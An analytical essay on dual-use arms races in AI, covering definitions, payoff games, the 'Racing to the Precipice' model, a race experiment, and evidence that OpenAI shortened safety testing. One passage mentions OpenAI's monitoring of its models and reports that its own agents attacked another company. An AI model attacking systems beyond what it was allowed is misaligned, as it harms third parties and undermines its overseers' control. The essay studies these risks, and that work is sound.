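# Dual-Use Arms Races in AI and Other Technologies: Whether Competitors Can Escape the Pressure, and What Fragility Means

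## What a dual-use arms race is

A dual-use arms race is a competition over a technology with both civilian and military uses, in which each side builds up its capability unusually fast because the others are doing the same. Nuclear fission can power cities or bombs, the laboratory methods used to make vaccines can also produce pathogens for weapons, and artificial intelligence (AI) can sort medical scans or pick out military targets. Firms and governments in these races often say they would slow down if their rivals did. It therefore matters whether they can escape the pressure to keep up, and whether that pressure makes them fragile while it lasts, meaning that the harm from a shock grows faster than the size of the shock.

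Scholars of war use "arms race" more narrowly than newspapers do. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. It requires "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations", caused by the rivalry itself rather than by domestic factors. The rivals must also have roughly comparable strength, and foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other.

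Wallace put normal growth in defence spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 percent, which can reach 20 or 25. By this measure, a state that modernises its forces with a particular enemy in mind is not in an arms race unless its spending grows that fast. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but much of the literature includes a rapid rise above normal levels. The standard cases are the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War and the Soviet-American nuclear race, in which both sides spent more and more, often for little or no relative gain.

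### Weapons and general-purpose technologies

Scharre classes AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, the internal combustion engine and computer networks, because it has many uses rather than a single one like a missile. States also compete over general-purpose technologies, which can decide the balance of power without being weapons, and the stakes can exceed those of any single weapon. Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per head between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by 7 percent. Europe and China had roughly similar shares of the world's manufacturing in 1790, but by 1900 Europe had 62 percent and China 6 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land.

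"Dual-use" describes technologies with both civilian and military uses, as well as tools that can both protect and harm. For example, a program that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who repairs them and the intruder who exploits them. Dual-use technologies differ in distinguishability (how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian) and in integration (how widely the armed forces and the economy use them). AI is hard to control because its military uses are difficult to distinguish and it is widely integrated, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*.

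### Three competitions under one name

That volume uses no single definition of a race, and it cites an article that counts five between the United States and China alone. Three broader categories are enough for most purposes.

Firms compete with one another for customers, investors and staff. Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, observed in Time in 2023 that it may matter little to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, though it matters a good deal to those chasing the fame and fortune. States compete for security and influence, but firms usually have a government above them that can impose limits on all of them. Scharre gives the example of high-speed automated trading, which contributed to sudden market crashes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when a price moves too fast, and every trader had to accept them. No authority can impose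 such a limit on two great powers, so they would have to agree on one themselves.

Attackers also compete with defenders. Biologists describe an arms race between predator and prey, in which better camouflage and better eyesight each favour the other. Drones and counter-drone systems compete in the same way, and a single country can pay for both. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $53.6 billion for a drone programme, including $14.4 billion for defence against drones. A treaty between two states might not end this contest, because criminals and insurgents can attack too.

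People who argue about regulation often confuse the three. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives examples, including a technology lobbyist who defended a proposed ten-year moratorium on US state AI laws by arguing that "we're in a race with China". A rule that binds every American firm equally need not change their positions relative to one another. Whether it weakens the United States' position relative to China is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

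### Races with and without a finish line

Most technologies, unlike the space race, have no point at which someone wins. Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the examples of electricity, cars and computers. Some inventors and firms grew rich from them, but the balance of power barely moved, and every developed country now has all three. He treats nuclear weapons as the exception because they are binary. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies still had slightly worse aircraft, but a country without atomic bombs has no slightly worse version to use instead.

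Alexander thinks AI resembles the stealth bomber except in one scenario, where a system improves itself so fast that whoever crosses some threshold first leaves everyone else behind for good. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that the possibility of such a lead could set off an arms race even if nobody ever gained one. In practice, how long a lead lasts has varied by technology.

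### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe the competitors' problem compactly. Suppose two sides, A and B, can each build a weapon that costs 2 units, and a side that has it alone can take 5 units from the other. If both build it, neither can take anything and each has wasted 2 units. Each cell in the table below gives A's result first, then B's.

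| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A does better by building (3 against 0). If B builds, A still does better by building (a loss of 2 against a loss of 5). The same is true for B, so both build and end at −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both sides building is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. Promises do not help, because each side gains by breaking them.

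Now suppose that everything else stays the same, but building also creates a danger to everyone, such as an accident nobody can contain. The danger lowers each side's payoff by 4 units on average, whether one of them builds or both do.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −9, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −9 | −6, −6 |

Each side now prefers to hold back if its rival does (0 against −1), but still prefers to build if its rival builds (−6 against −9). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but are tempted to chase a hare alone if they doubt their companions. It has one equilibrium in which both sides hold back and another in which both build, and which one they reach depends on how much they trust each other. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice only for a side that thinks the chance of its rival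 holding back is above three in four. In the prisoner's dilemma this estimate doesn't matter, because building is better whatever the rival does.

Researchers disagree about which game AI competition resembles. Katzke and Futerman (2024), writing about a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), say it matches the second table, which they call a "trust dilemma". They start from two assumptions that might motivate the United States to race, that superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. From these they infer that racing raises the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the systems, and threatens liberal democracy at home. The opposing view appears in the title of a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The disagreement is about the size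 of the payoffs, above all the shared danger, because changing that one number turned the first table into the second.

### Whether AI is an arms race at all

Scharre argued in 2021 that the competition in AI was not an arms race, because AI is not a weapon and military spending on it was far below Wallace's standard. An outside estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Private firms were spending far more, but mostly not on arms.

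The spending half of that argument is out of date. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, its first dedicated budget line for them, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). For fiscal 2027 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, requested $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy", about 7 percent of its total request of $1.45 trillion. That includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. The trade outlet MeriTalk counted only AI and the command systems that join the services together, and arrived at $58.5 billion, or 4 percent. Neither figure is strictly comparable with the 2020 estimate, which covered only research, but a change in bookkeeping is unlikely to explain a rise this large.

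The defence request as a whole is 44 percent above the previous year's budget, MeriTalk reported, far over Wallace's 10 percent line. But it is only a request, and all of the $102.5 billion is in a $350 billion package that Congress would have to pass separately. The House Appropriations Committee called that plan "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*, and gave the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group $1 billion in its own bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems combined. Without the $350 billion, the request would be roughly 9 percent above the previous year's budget before adjusting for inflation, just under the line.

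Wallace's other conditions are harder to check. The growth has to come from rivalry, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the reason for its recommendation. But the largest part of the $350 billion package, $113 billion, is for the defence industrial base, and the department justifies it partly as a revival of American industry, which looks like the kind of domestic motive Wallace excluded. The committee also puts its recommended defence budget at 3.22 percent of national output, well below the Cold War average. And the test requires abnormal growth on both sides, while American figures can show it on only one. The evidence no longer justifies flatly denying that there is an arms race, but it is not yet enough to establish that there is one.

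Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma", for a situation in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Making a rival less safe can help a state by deterring the rival, but if the rival responds, both can end up worse off than before. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly out of fear of French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more as a result, and neither side gained a significant advantage. Scharre worries that AI could lead to a similar outcome, with each military automating more of its operations to keep up with the other's speed, until events on the battlefield move too fast for the people meant to be directing them. He grants that this would be an arms race in the biologists' sense.

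Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, argue that "race" is also the wrong word, because AI competition has no finish line. A lead in military AI could become permanent only if the leader used it to conquer or permanently cripple its rival, which is not what most people understand by winning a race. The leader's knowledge also spreads to its rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept its methods quiet. The release alone showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. A leader that speeds up can therefore speed up its rivals too. Arbel and Tokson concede that knowledge of how to make stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines has not spread in this way, because making them depends on factories and on skills nobody can copy from a paper.

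Their argument is a stronger objection to the slogan "winning the race" than to the term "arms race". Wallace's definition doesn't require a finish line, and the naval race before 1914 didn't have one. Two states can exhaust their resources competing for an advantage that neither will keep.

Grace's objection is more fundamental because it applies at any level of spending. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she distinguishes whether people are racing from whether their incentives make racing wise. Chess champions might play chess fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, but their strategy would be badly mistaken. She compares the AI race to a set of cities, each rushing to drag a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies do the same, with nobody sure whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The fact that neighbouring cities are bringing in horses is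 a poor reason for a city to want the biggest one.

The two payoff tables support Grace's main point. Both include an outcome in which both sides build, so an observer who sees only that both are building cannot tell which table applies. If the horse is likely enough to hold soldiers who will sack the city that admits it, neither table applies, and a city should leave its horse outside whatever the others do. Grace does not claim to know what is in the horses, but she argues that developers who impose risks on other people, or who dismiss coordination as hopeless, are justified only if the incentives are those of a race, and that the fact that everyone is building does not establish this.

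One could object that rivals who believe they are in a race will behave as if they were, whatever a definition or a payoff table implies. Senior officials hold this belief, or at least profess it. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has said that in military AI "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of AI imperfectly aligned with human aims. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, so a state might attack to forestall a weapon its rival could never have built. Arbel and Tokson accept much of this but draw the opposite lesson. They argue that each side's investment looks like hostile intent to the other, and that talking about a race may create one. Scharre likewise advises governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race", because such claims can encourage other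 states to skimp on testing.

How much such talk matters depends on the game. In the stag hunt above, a minister who announces that his country will go as fast as it can makes his rival think he is less likely to hold back. Once the rival puts that likelihood below three in four, the rival's best choice is to build, so the expectation of a race produces one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same announcement changes nothing, because both sides were going to build anyway.

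## Why competing developers release early

In the two games above, each side either built or held back. An AI firm with a nearly finished model usually has to decide only how much longer to test it before release. That decision depends on the reward for being first and on how much speed, money or performance the firm would give up to make the model safer. It also depends on how much of any harm would fall on other people, and on how much the firm fears that a rival is about to overtake it.

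Suppose a firm could lower the chance of a serious failure by 2 percentage points by testing for three more months. A failure would cost the firm $1 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, and everyone else $9 billion. The firm thinks that if it waits, there is an even chance that a rival will release first, which would cost the firm $100 million. Leaving aside the price of the tests, waiting saves the firm $20 million on average (2 percent of $1 billion) and costs it $50 million (half of $100 million), so it releases now. If it had to pay for all $10 billion of harm, waiting would save it $200 million on average, and it would finish testing.

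The firm's fear of falling behind depends on how likely it thinks a rival is to overtake it if it waits. If it put the chance of losing first place at one in ten, waiting would cost it only $10 million, and it would wait even if the law and its concern for others stayed the same. But each firm that releases early gives its rivals a reason to raise their own estimates of that chance.

Each month of delay also uses up a larger share of a short lead than of a long one, although a short lead is worth less in total. If a firm expected to be four months ahead, as OpenAI was of DeepSeek with o1, and spent six months testing, its rival would catch up before the firm released its model.

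Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the harm to others will grow as AI systems take on longer tasks. More computing power keeps making AI work cheaper, but checking it takes human time, which doesn't get cheaper. People can check a chatbot's reply in seconds, but checking what an autonomous program did over several days may cost a firm more than the work is worth to it. Firms then gain by deploying systems whose work nobody has checked, because they keep the profit and share the risk with everyone else. This argument about incentives is theoretical and doesn't measure how many firms behave this way.

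*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who rated competition between developers or states as the most severe of 24 risks, tied with dangerous AI capabilities. They estimated a 16.6 percent chance that, if current practices continue, this competition will cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They also judged that users and the public are most exposed to AI risks, while developers and governments have most of the responsibility for reducing them. However, the survey's definition of competition already stated that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, so the answers show how much this worries the experts and are weaker evidence than a test of whether racing has that effect.

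### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competitors would cut safety if they could choose any level of it. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a ceiling µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

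A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. "Racing to the Precipice" suggests this was close to the state of AI research when it was written, because groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If both teams choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.8 while its rival stays at 1, it wins 68 percent of the time and its AI works in 80 percent of those cases, so its expected payoff rises to 0.54. The rival then has a reason to cut too, and the cuts continue until neither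 team would gain by cutting further.

To find where they stop, consider a very small cut, ε. It raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally safe rival. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (e × n),

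or at complete safety if this formula gives more than 1. With the numbers above, s is 0.5. The chance of disaster is 50 percent, and each team now expects 0.25, half of what it would get if both were fully safe. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both would prefer joint restraint but neither will keep to it alone.

If enmity falls to 0.5, a team still strongly prefers its own success but gets something from its rival's. When both teams are fully safe, each has an expected payoff of 0.75. If one team alone cuts its safety to 0.8, its expected payoff drops to 0.70, so neither team cuts safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

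These results change when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. With two teams and full enmity, its best safety level is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2. When every team's capability is known to all, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level the runner-up could overtake it and still have some chance of success. At an enmity of 0.5, the same leader chooses a safety level of 0.6.

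The table shows the chance of disaster under the authors' formulas. The ceiling on capability is 1 except in the last row.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, enmity 1, ceiling 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

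More enmity between teams raises the risk. A lower ceiling on capability also raises it, because the teams are then closer together and cutting safety moves a team further up the ranking. Extra teams usually raise the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and the ceiling is high. For example, with a ceiling of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is unlikely to be weak.

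The paper's abstract says that danger increases the more the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The formulas only partly support this. Ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge. But in the second row of the table, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own, while in the last row it is more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust they need for an agreement, so the model is a poor argument for secrecy in general.

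These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single winner and a finish line, and Arbel and Tokson deny that AI competition has either. It also leaves out harm to bystanders, which would make a disaster worse but give the teams no reason to be more careful, since they would not suffer it. The model is still useful because it shows that teams that fully understand the danger, and would suffer from it themselves, can accept an even chance of disaster.

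### An experiment with a simulated race

Real people may not calculate as these teams do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a one-in-five chance of ending it. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

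Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings, but only if they won or tied. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A player in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered their predictions that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The two groups chose Unsafe almost equally often, and people who accepted riskier gambles in a separate task were not significantly more likely to choose it.

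The payoffs may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and each receives 59 units. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe in a single round, that player wins the whole prize. Even in the group with a 90 percent maximum risk, one Unsafe choice carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, so the player's expected payoff is 99 units. A very small lead was therefore worth a great deal, as in a market where the first product takes most of the customers.

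The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. Players in this group behaved differently from the others, but the paper is inconsistent about how. According to a figure caption, they played Unsafe less often than the other two groups, whereas the test statistics and regression coefficients indicate that they played it more often, as the revised model predicts.

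The paper's main conclusions come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. A rival's last move best predicted what a player did next. In the fullest regressions, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe choice was 0.64 or 0.61, depending on whether the analysis included the player's own first move, so the odds of the player choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 or 1.8 times as high. If a player who had just chosen Safe had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move, that chance would be about 65 percent after an Unsafe one. In a different regression, which gave each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the coefficient fell to 0.28 and narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

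The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, the effect in the title, is weaker than the evidence that they copy their rivals. In the simplest regression that included race position, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, contrary to the title, but the result was not significant at 5 percent. In the fuller regressions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often if both players had just chosen Safe. This result was significant when the analysis included the player's first move (p = 0.048) but not otherwise (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates again showed more Unsafe play by those who were ahead.

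"Drives" is also too strong a verb. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that each choice depends on everything both players did before it, so their estimates show associations rather than causes. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so the results cannot show whether competition itself made people less careful than they would have been working alone. Setbacks harmed only the player who took the risk, so the experiment did not test the effect of harm to others. It does give tentative evidence that unsafe behaviour by one competitor encourages it in another, which is one part of the mechanism.

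### Evidence from AI firms

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it allowed for safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) described a cut from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. Both articles relied on the Financial Times, so they count as one piece of evidence, based largely on what people involved in the testing told the newspaper.

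Days after that report, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave a technical reason for faster tests. The firm could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and it had built automated tests to keep up, while experts continued to do slower reviews. If a new model differs little from the last one, a week of automated testing might cover what once took months. The number of days is therefore a poor measure of how careful the testing was, though this would not answer the complaint about biological weapons.

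A policy clause is firmer evidence because OpenAI published it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling the most severe risks, allows the firm to lower its own safeguards in an area where another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

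OpenAI's stated reason is that withholding a dangerous capability protects people less once it is available elsewhere, which is different from a fear of losing customers. This is true of some harms. If one model already explains how to carry out an attack, another model's refusal does little to stop the attacker. But a second unsafe system can still add to the danger, for instance by reaching many more users or by failing in ways that the first does not. The framework leaves OpenAI to judge whether it would.

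The clause also limits how far standards can fall. Two firms that both followed it could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each may relax only to a level above the other's. A third firm with very weak safeguards could still lead both to lower theirs to just above its own level. The clause makes OpenAI's restraint depend on other firms' restraint, somewhat like the players who answered an Unsafe move with one of their own, except that OpenAI has promised to keep its safeguards above its rival's.

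When OpenAI's safety advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", which includes dangerous models that other firms have released. The framework requires OpenAI to announce when it lowers its required safeguards, but not when it routinely weighs this baseline, so a rival's release could influence a decision without anyone outside the firm knowing.

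The framework permits OpenAI to relax its safeguards, but that is not evidence that it has done so. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework. By then it also had to meet new legal duties, including the Californian and European Union rules listed in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A legal minimum that covers every competitor limits how far a clause like this can lower standards.

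Outsiders may find the timing of safety reports easier to check than the testing itself. OpenAI promised in 2025 to keep publishing its safety findings with each frontier release. A late report would mean that the firm released the product before explaining the risks to the public. But outsiders could not tell from the delay alone whether the tests were unfinished or the firm was slow to write them up.

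OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the firm's new monitoring of advanced models uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A rival with the same chips and no monitoring could therefore do about a fifth more of that work. OpenAI also reports that tighter security was very expensive and delayed its research. It accepted these burdens, and briefly paused some training, while it was still competing. This contradicts the theory that competitors always cut safety to the minimum, though OpenAI acted only after its own agents had attacked another company.

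None of these documents establishes that fear of a particular rival led OpenAI to shorten a particular test. City AM's article plausibly connects the cuts to competition with Google, Meta and xAI, but a firm may also hurry because its investors want revenue or its engineers trust the new tests. Direct evidence of motive is rare and usually comes from inside a firm. In early 2023, when Microsoft was adding AI to its search engine, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that stopping to worry about "things that can be fixed later" would be an "absolutely fatal error". His reasoning is very close to the reasoning in the model, though the email doesn't show what the company's testers did.

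### Early release as a way of learning

Schillace's phrase about fixing things later also contains the best argument for releasing early. Some faults appear only when people use a system for real work, so keeping it in the laboratory longer may delay finding those faults without preventing them. OpenAI's framework treats capability test results as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of a model than the testers did.

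OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the firm gave some of its staff access to a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. They saw failures that existing tests had missed. The firm withdrew the model, used the failures to design new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concludes that the experience supports "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems in stages and learning from each one.

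The case shows that use can reveal what tests miss. But this was limited use inside OpenAI, which could watch the model closely and withdraw it without losing customers to a rival. A public launch exposes far more people to the model, most of whom never agreed to take part in a trial. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. OpenAI could have learned the same lessons without a public release, so the case supports a small early trial better than an early launch.

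How much a firm learns also depends on how quickly a fault becomes visible. A user who asks for a few lines of code can run them at once and complain if they fail. When a system manages a long project, its mistakes may stay hidden for months, and Catalini and colleagues expect checking to fall furthest behind on this kind of work. Early release then causes harm long before the firm learns from it. The same is true of rare disasters, because a firm can learn little from a thousand uneventful days about a failure that happens once in ten thousand days.

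Competition also affects what a firm does with the information. In the example at the start of this section, a firm that released early and then found a serious fault would face the same calculation again. It would lose customers if it withdrew the product for three months, while most of the harm from leaving it on sale would fall on other people. Early release makes a system safer only if the developer is willing to stop and repair it, but the fear of falling behind that led it to release early is also a reason to keep selling.

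## The argument that technological races do not end

The fear of falling behind would do less damage if it were temporary. A firm or a state could hurry now and repair its mistakes once the race was over. According to an old argument, that time never comes. The argument has four premises:

1. The technology gives those who have it an advantage over those who lack it.
2. No authority stands above the rivals and can make all of them stop.
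3. If one rival holds back, another will exploit its restraint.
4. No rival can gain a lead that is large enough, and lasts long enough, to end the contest.

If all four are true, every rival always has something to lose by slowing down, so the competitive pressure persists. A state can still resist the pressure and accept the loss, just as a firm can turn down a profitable contract. But if states that do so tend to lose influence or disappear, most of the survivors will be states that raced.

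### Where the argument comes from

In *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), the American writer Andrew Schmookler asks the reader to imagine several tribes living within reach of one another. They can all have peace if they all choose it, but no tribe can choose it for the others. If one sets out to conquer, it may destroy a neighbour, or absorb it and change its way of life. A third tribe may flee to land that nobody wants. A fourth may defend itself successfully, but only by copying the aggressor's weapons and organisation. In every case the aggressor's ways spread, so a single tribe can force all the others to seek power.

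Schmookler compares the process with what happened to a species of pale moth in Britain when coal dust coated everything. Predators ate the pale moths, and the species darkened over generations, although darkness never became central to how a moth lived. Similarly, he does not claim that people care mainly about power. He also thinks a society can never safely stop gaining power, because people keep inventing. Ancient Rome's forces, for example, could not hold even a weak region today. He thinks the only escape is to move beyond the reach of other societies, which hardly anyone can still do.

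He accepts that weak societies can last for centuries before a stronger one absorbs them. This makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can always reply that a surviving peaceful society will be absorbed later.

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter reached a similar conclusion in his 1988 book, *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* summarises. In Tainter's account, societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers and specialists, and each addition tends to cost more and achieve less than the one before. A society with no strong neighbours can shed this burden by breaking up into smaller units, but if it has rivals of equal strength, one of them would take it over. Tainter wrote of modern states that "none can dare withdraw from this spiral" without diplomatic guarantees, which he thought unrealistic.

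One of Tainter's closest parallels is the Maya, whose cities competed by adding people, farming more intensively and building monuments. Their art showed visitors how harshly they treated prisoners. In his account, such rivals exhaust themselves at about the same time and collapse together, so the race ends only when everyone in it is ruined.

The review's anonymous author points out that Tainter expected no modern state to collapse alone, but the Soviet Union soon did. Russia's experience afterward also counts against the idea that a state cannot drop out of an arms race. It cut its forces drastically in the 1990s and nobody conquered it, probably because it kept its nuclear weapons. A state may be able to leave most of a competition if it keeps the one weapon that deters invasion.

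In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe used the same idea to defend a moderate form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. He called his mechanism "military–economic adaptationism", in which military and economic competition limits which combinations of technology and social organisation can survive. Someone who studies one invention in one town will find people making real choices about it, but over centuries and across many states, competition favours whatever makes a society stronger or richer.

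Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, turn this into a claim that historical data can test. They argue that leaders push harder for their countries to adopt new technology when competition between states is stronger, because they fear attack or coercion. If so, the pressure should ease when international competition does, even though no authority stands above the states.

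### Objections to the premises

In *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, Bertram claims only that a higher level of technology improves a state's or culture's chance of survival. Some states will go without a technology and suffer no harm.

An advantage can also stop mattering, because a state that can already destroy its enemy gains little from more destructive power. In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) observed that arms races would be impossible if every state had an absolute goal, such as a fixed number of ships, because no state would need to respond to another. He doubted that states could keep to such goals for long. After a law of 1893 enlarged its army, Germany considered itself invulnerable on land and turned to building a navy. In 1911 it discovered that its army had become weaker than those of France and Russia, and it rushed to catch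 up. How much a state needs depends on what its rivals have, and new inventions can change it.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) also disputes how hard it is to resist a valuable technology. Grace lists technologies that people have held back out of caution or for ethical reasons, including nuclear power, geoengineering and the genetic alteration of humans. Countries have mostly avoided genetically altering humans, even though it might have made them more competitive and they had no explicit agreement to avoid it. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Sometimes people simply fail to pursue a valuable technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affects bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

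But few of these technologies would have helped one state defeat another within a few years. Penicillin went into mass production only during the Second World War, when armies needed it. Grace's examples are good evidence that commercial and humanitarian pressure is weaker than people assume, but poorer evidence about military pressure.

States also do not always respond to military pressure by adapting. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Meiji Japan modernised its state successfully while Qing China failed. China's failure matters less for Dafoe's mechanism than it seems, because competition can favour strong states even when weak ones learn nothing from it, as when Japan defeated China in the war of 1894–95.

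The premise that no authority can stop the rivals is true of states but usually false of firms. States sometimes restrain themselves even without such an authority. Grace notes that countries with different cultures have often settled on similar limits, either because they had the same interests or because a practice became shameful. Old enemies can also become allies. France and Germany were opponents in three of the thirteen arms races that Huntington lists, and today neither arms against the other, but it took two world wars and a shared fear of the Soviet Union to bring them together.

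Restraint puts a developer at a disadvantage only if a rival's gain is its own loss. Grace tested this in a simple model of two AI developers who divide their effort between speed and safety, where half of each developer's safety work also makes the other's system safer. In one example, an unsafe system has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the opponent puts everything into speed and is more likely to misuse a victory. A developer that puts everything into safety is certain to lose this race, but it should still do so, because giving the winner's system half the safety it could have is worth more than the chance of winning it gives up. Grace warns that the results change with the assumptions. This one depends on the rival using the safety work.

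A rival also has to be trying to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China is not obviously racing to build superintelligence, at least in public, and that neither side yet shows the secrecy of the nuclear race. It adds that the United States has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. However, this argument relies on public conduct, which is weak evidence about secret programmes.

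AI might overturn the claim that no lead can last. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would gain an almost permanent lead. Two rival governments would therefore race through what the article calls a "suicide region", where each knows that the technology is unsafe but fears the other's success more. On this view, the danger does not deter them because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize.

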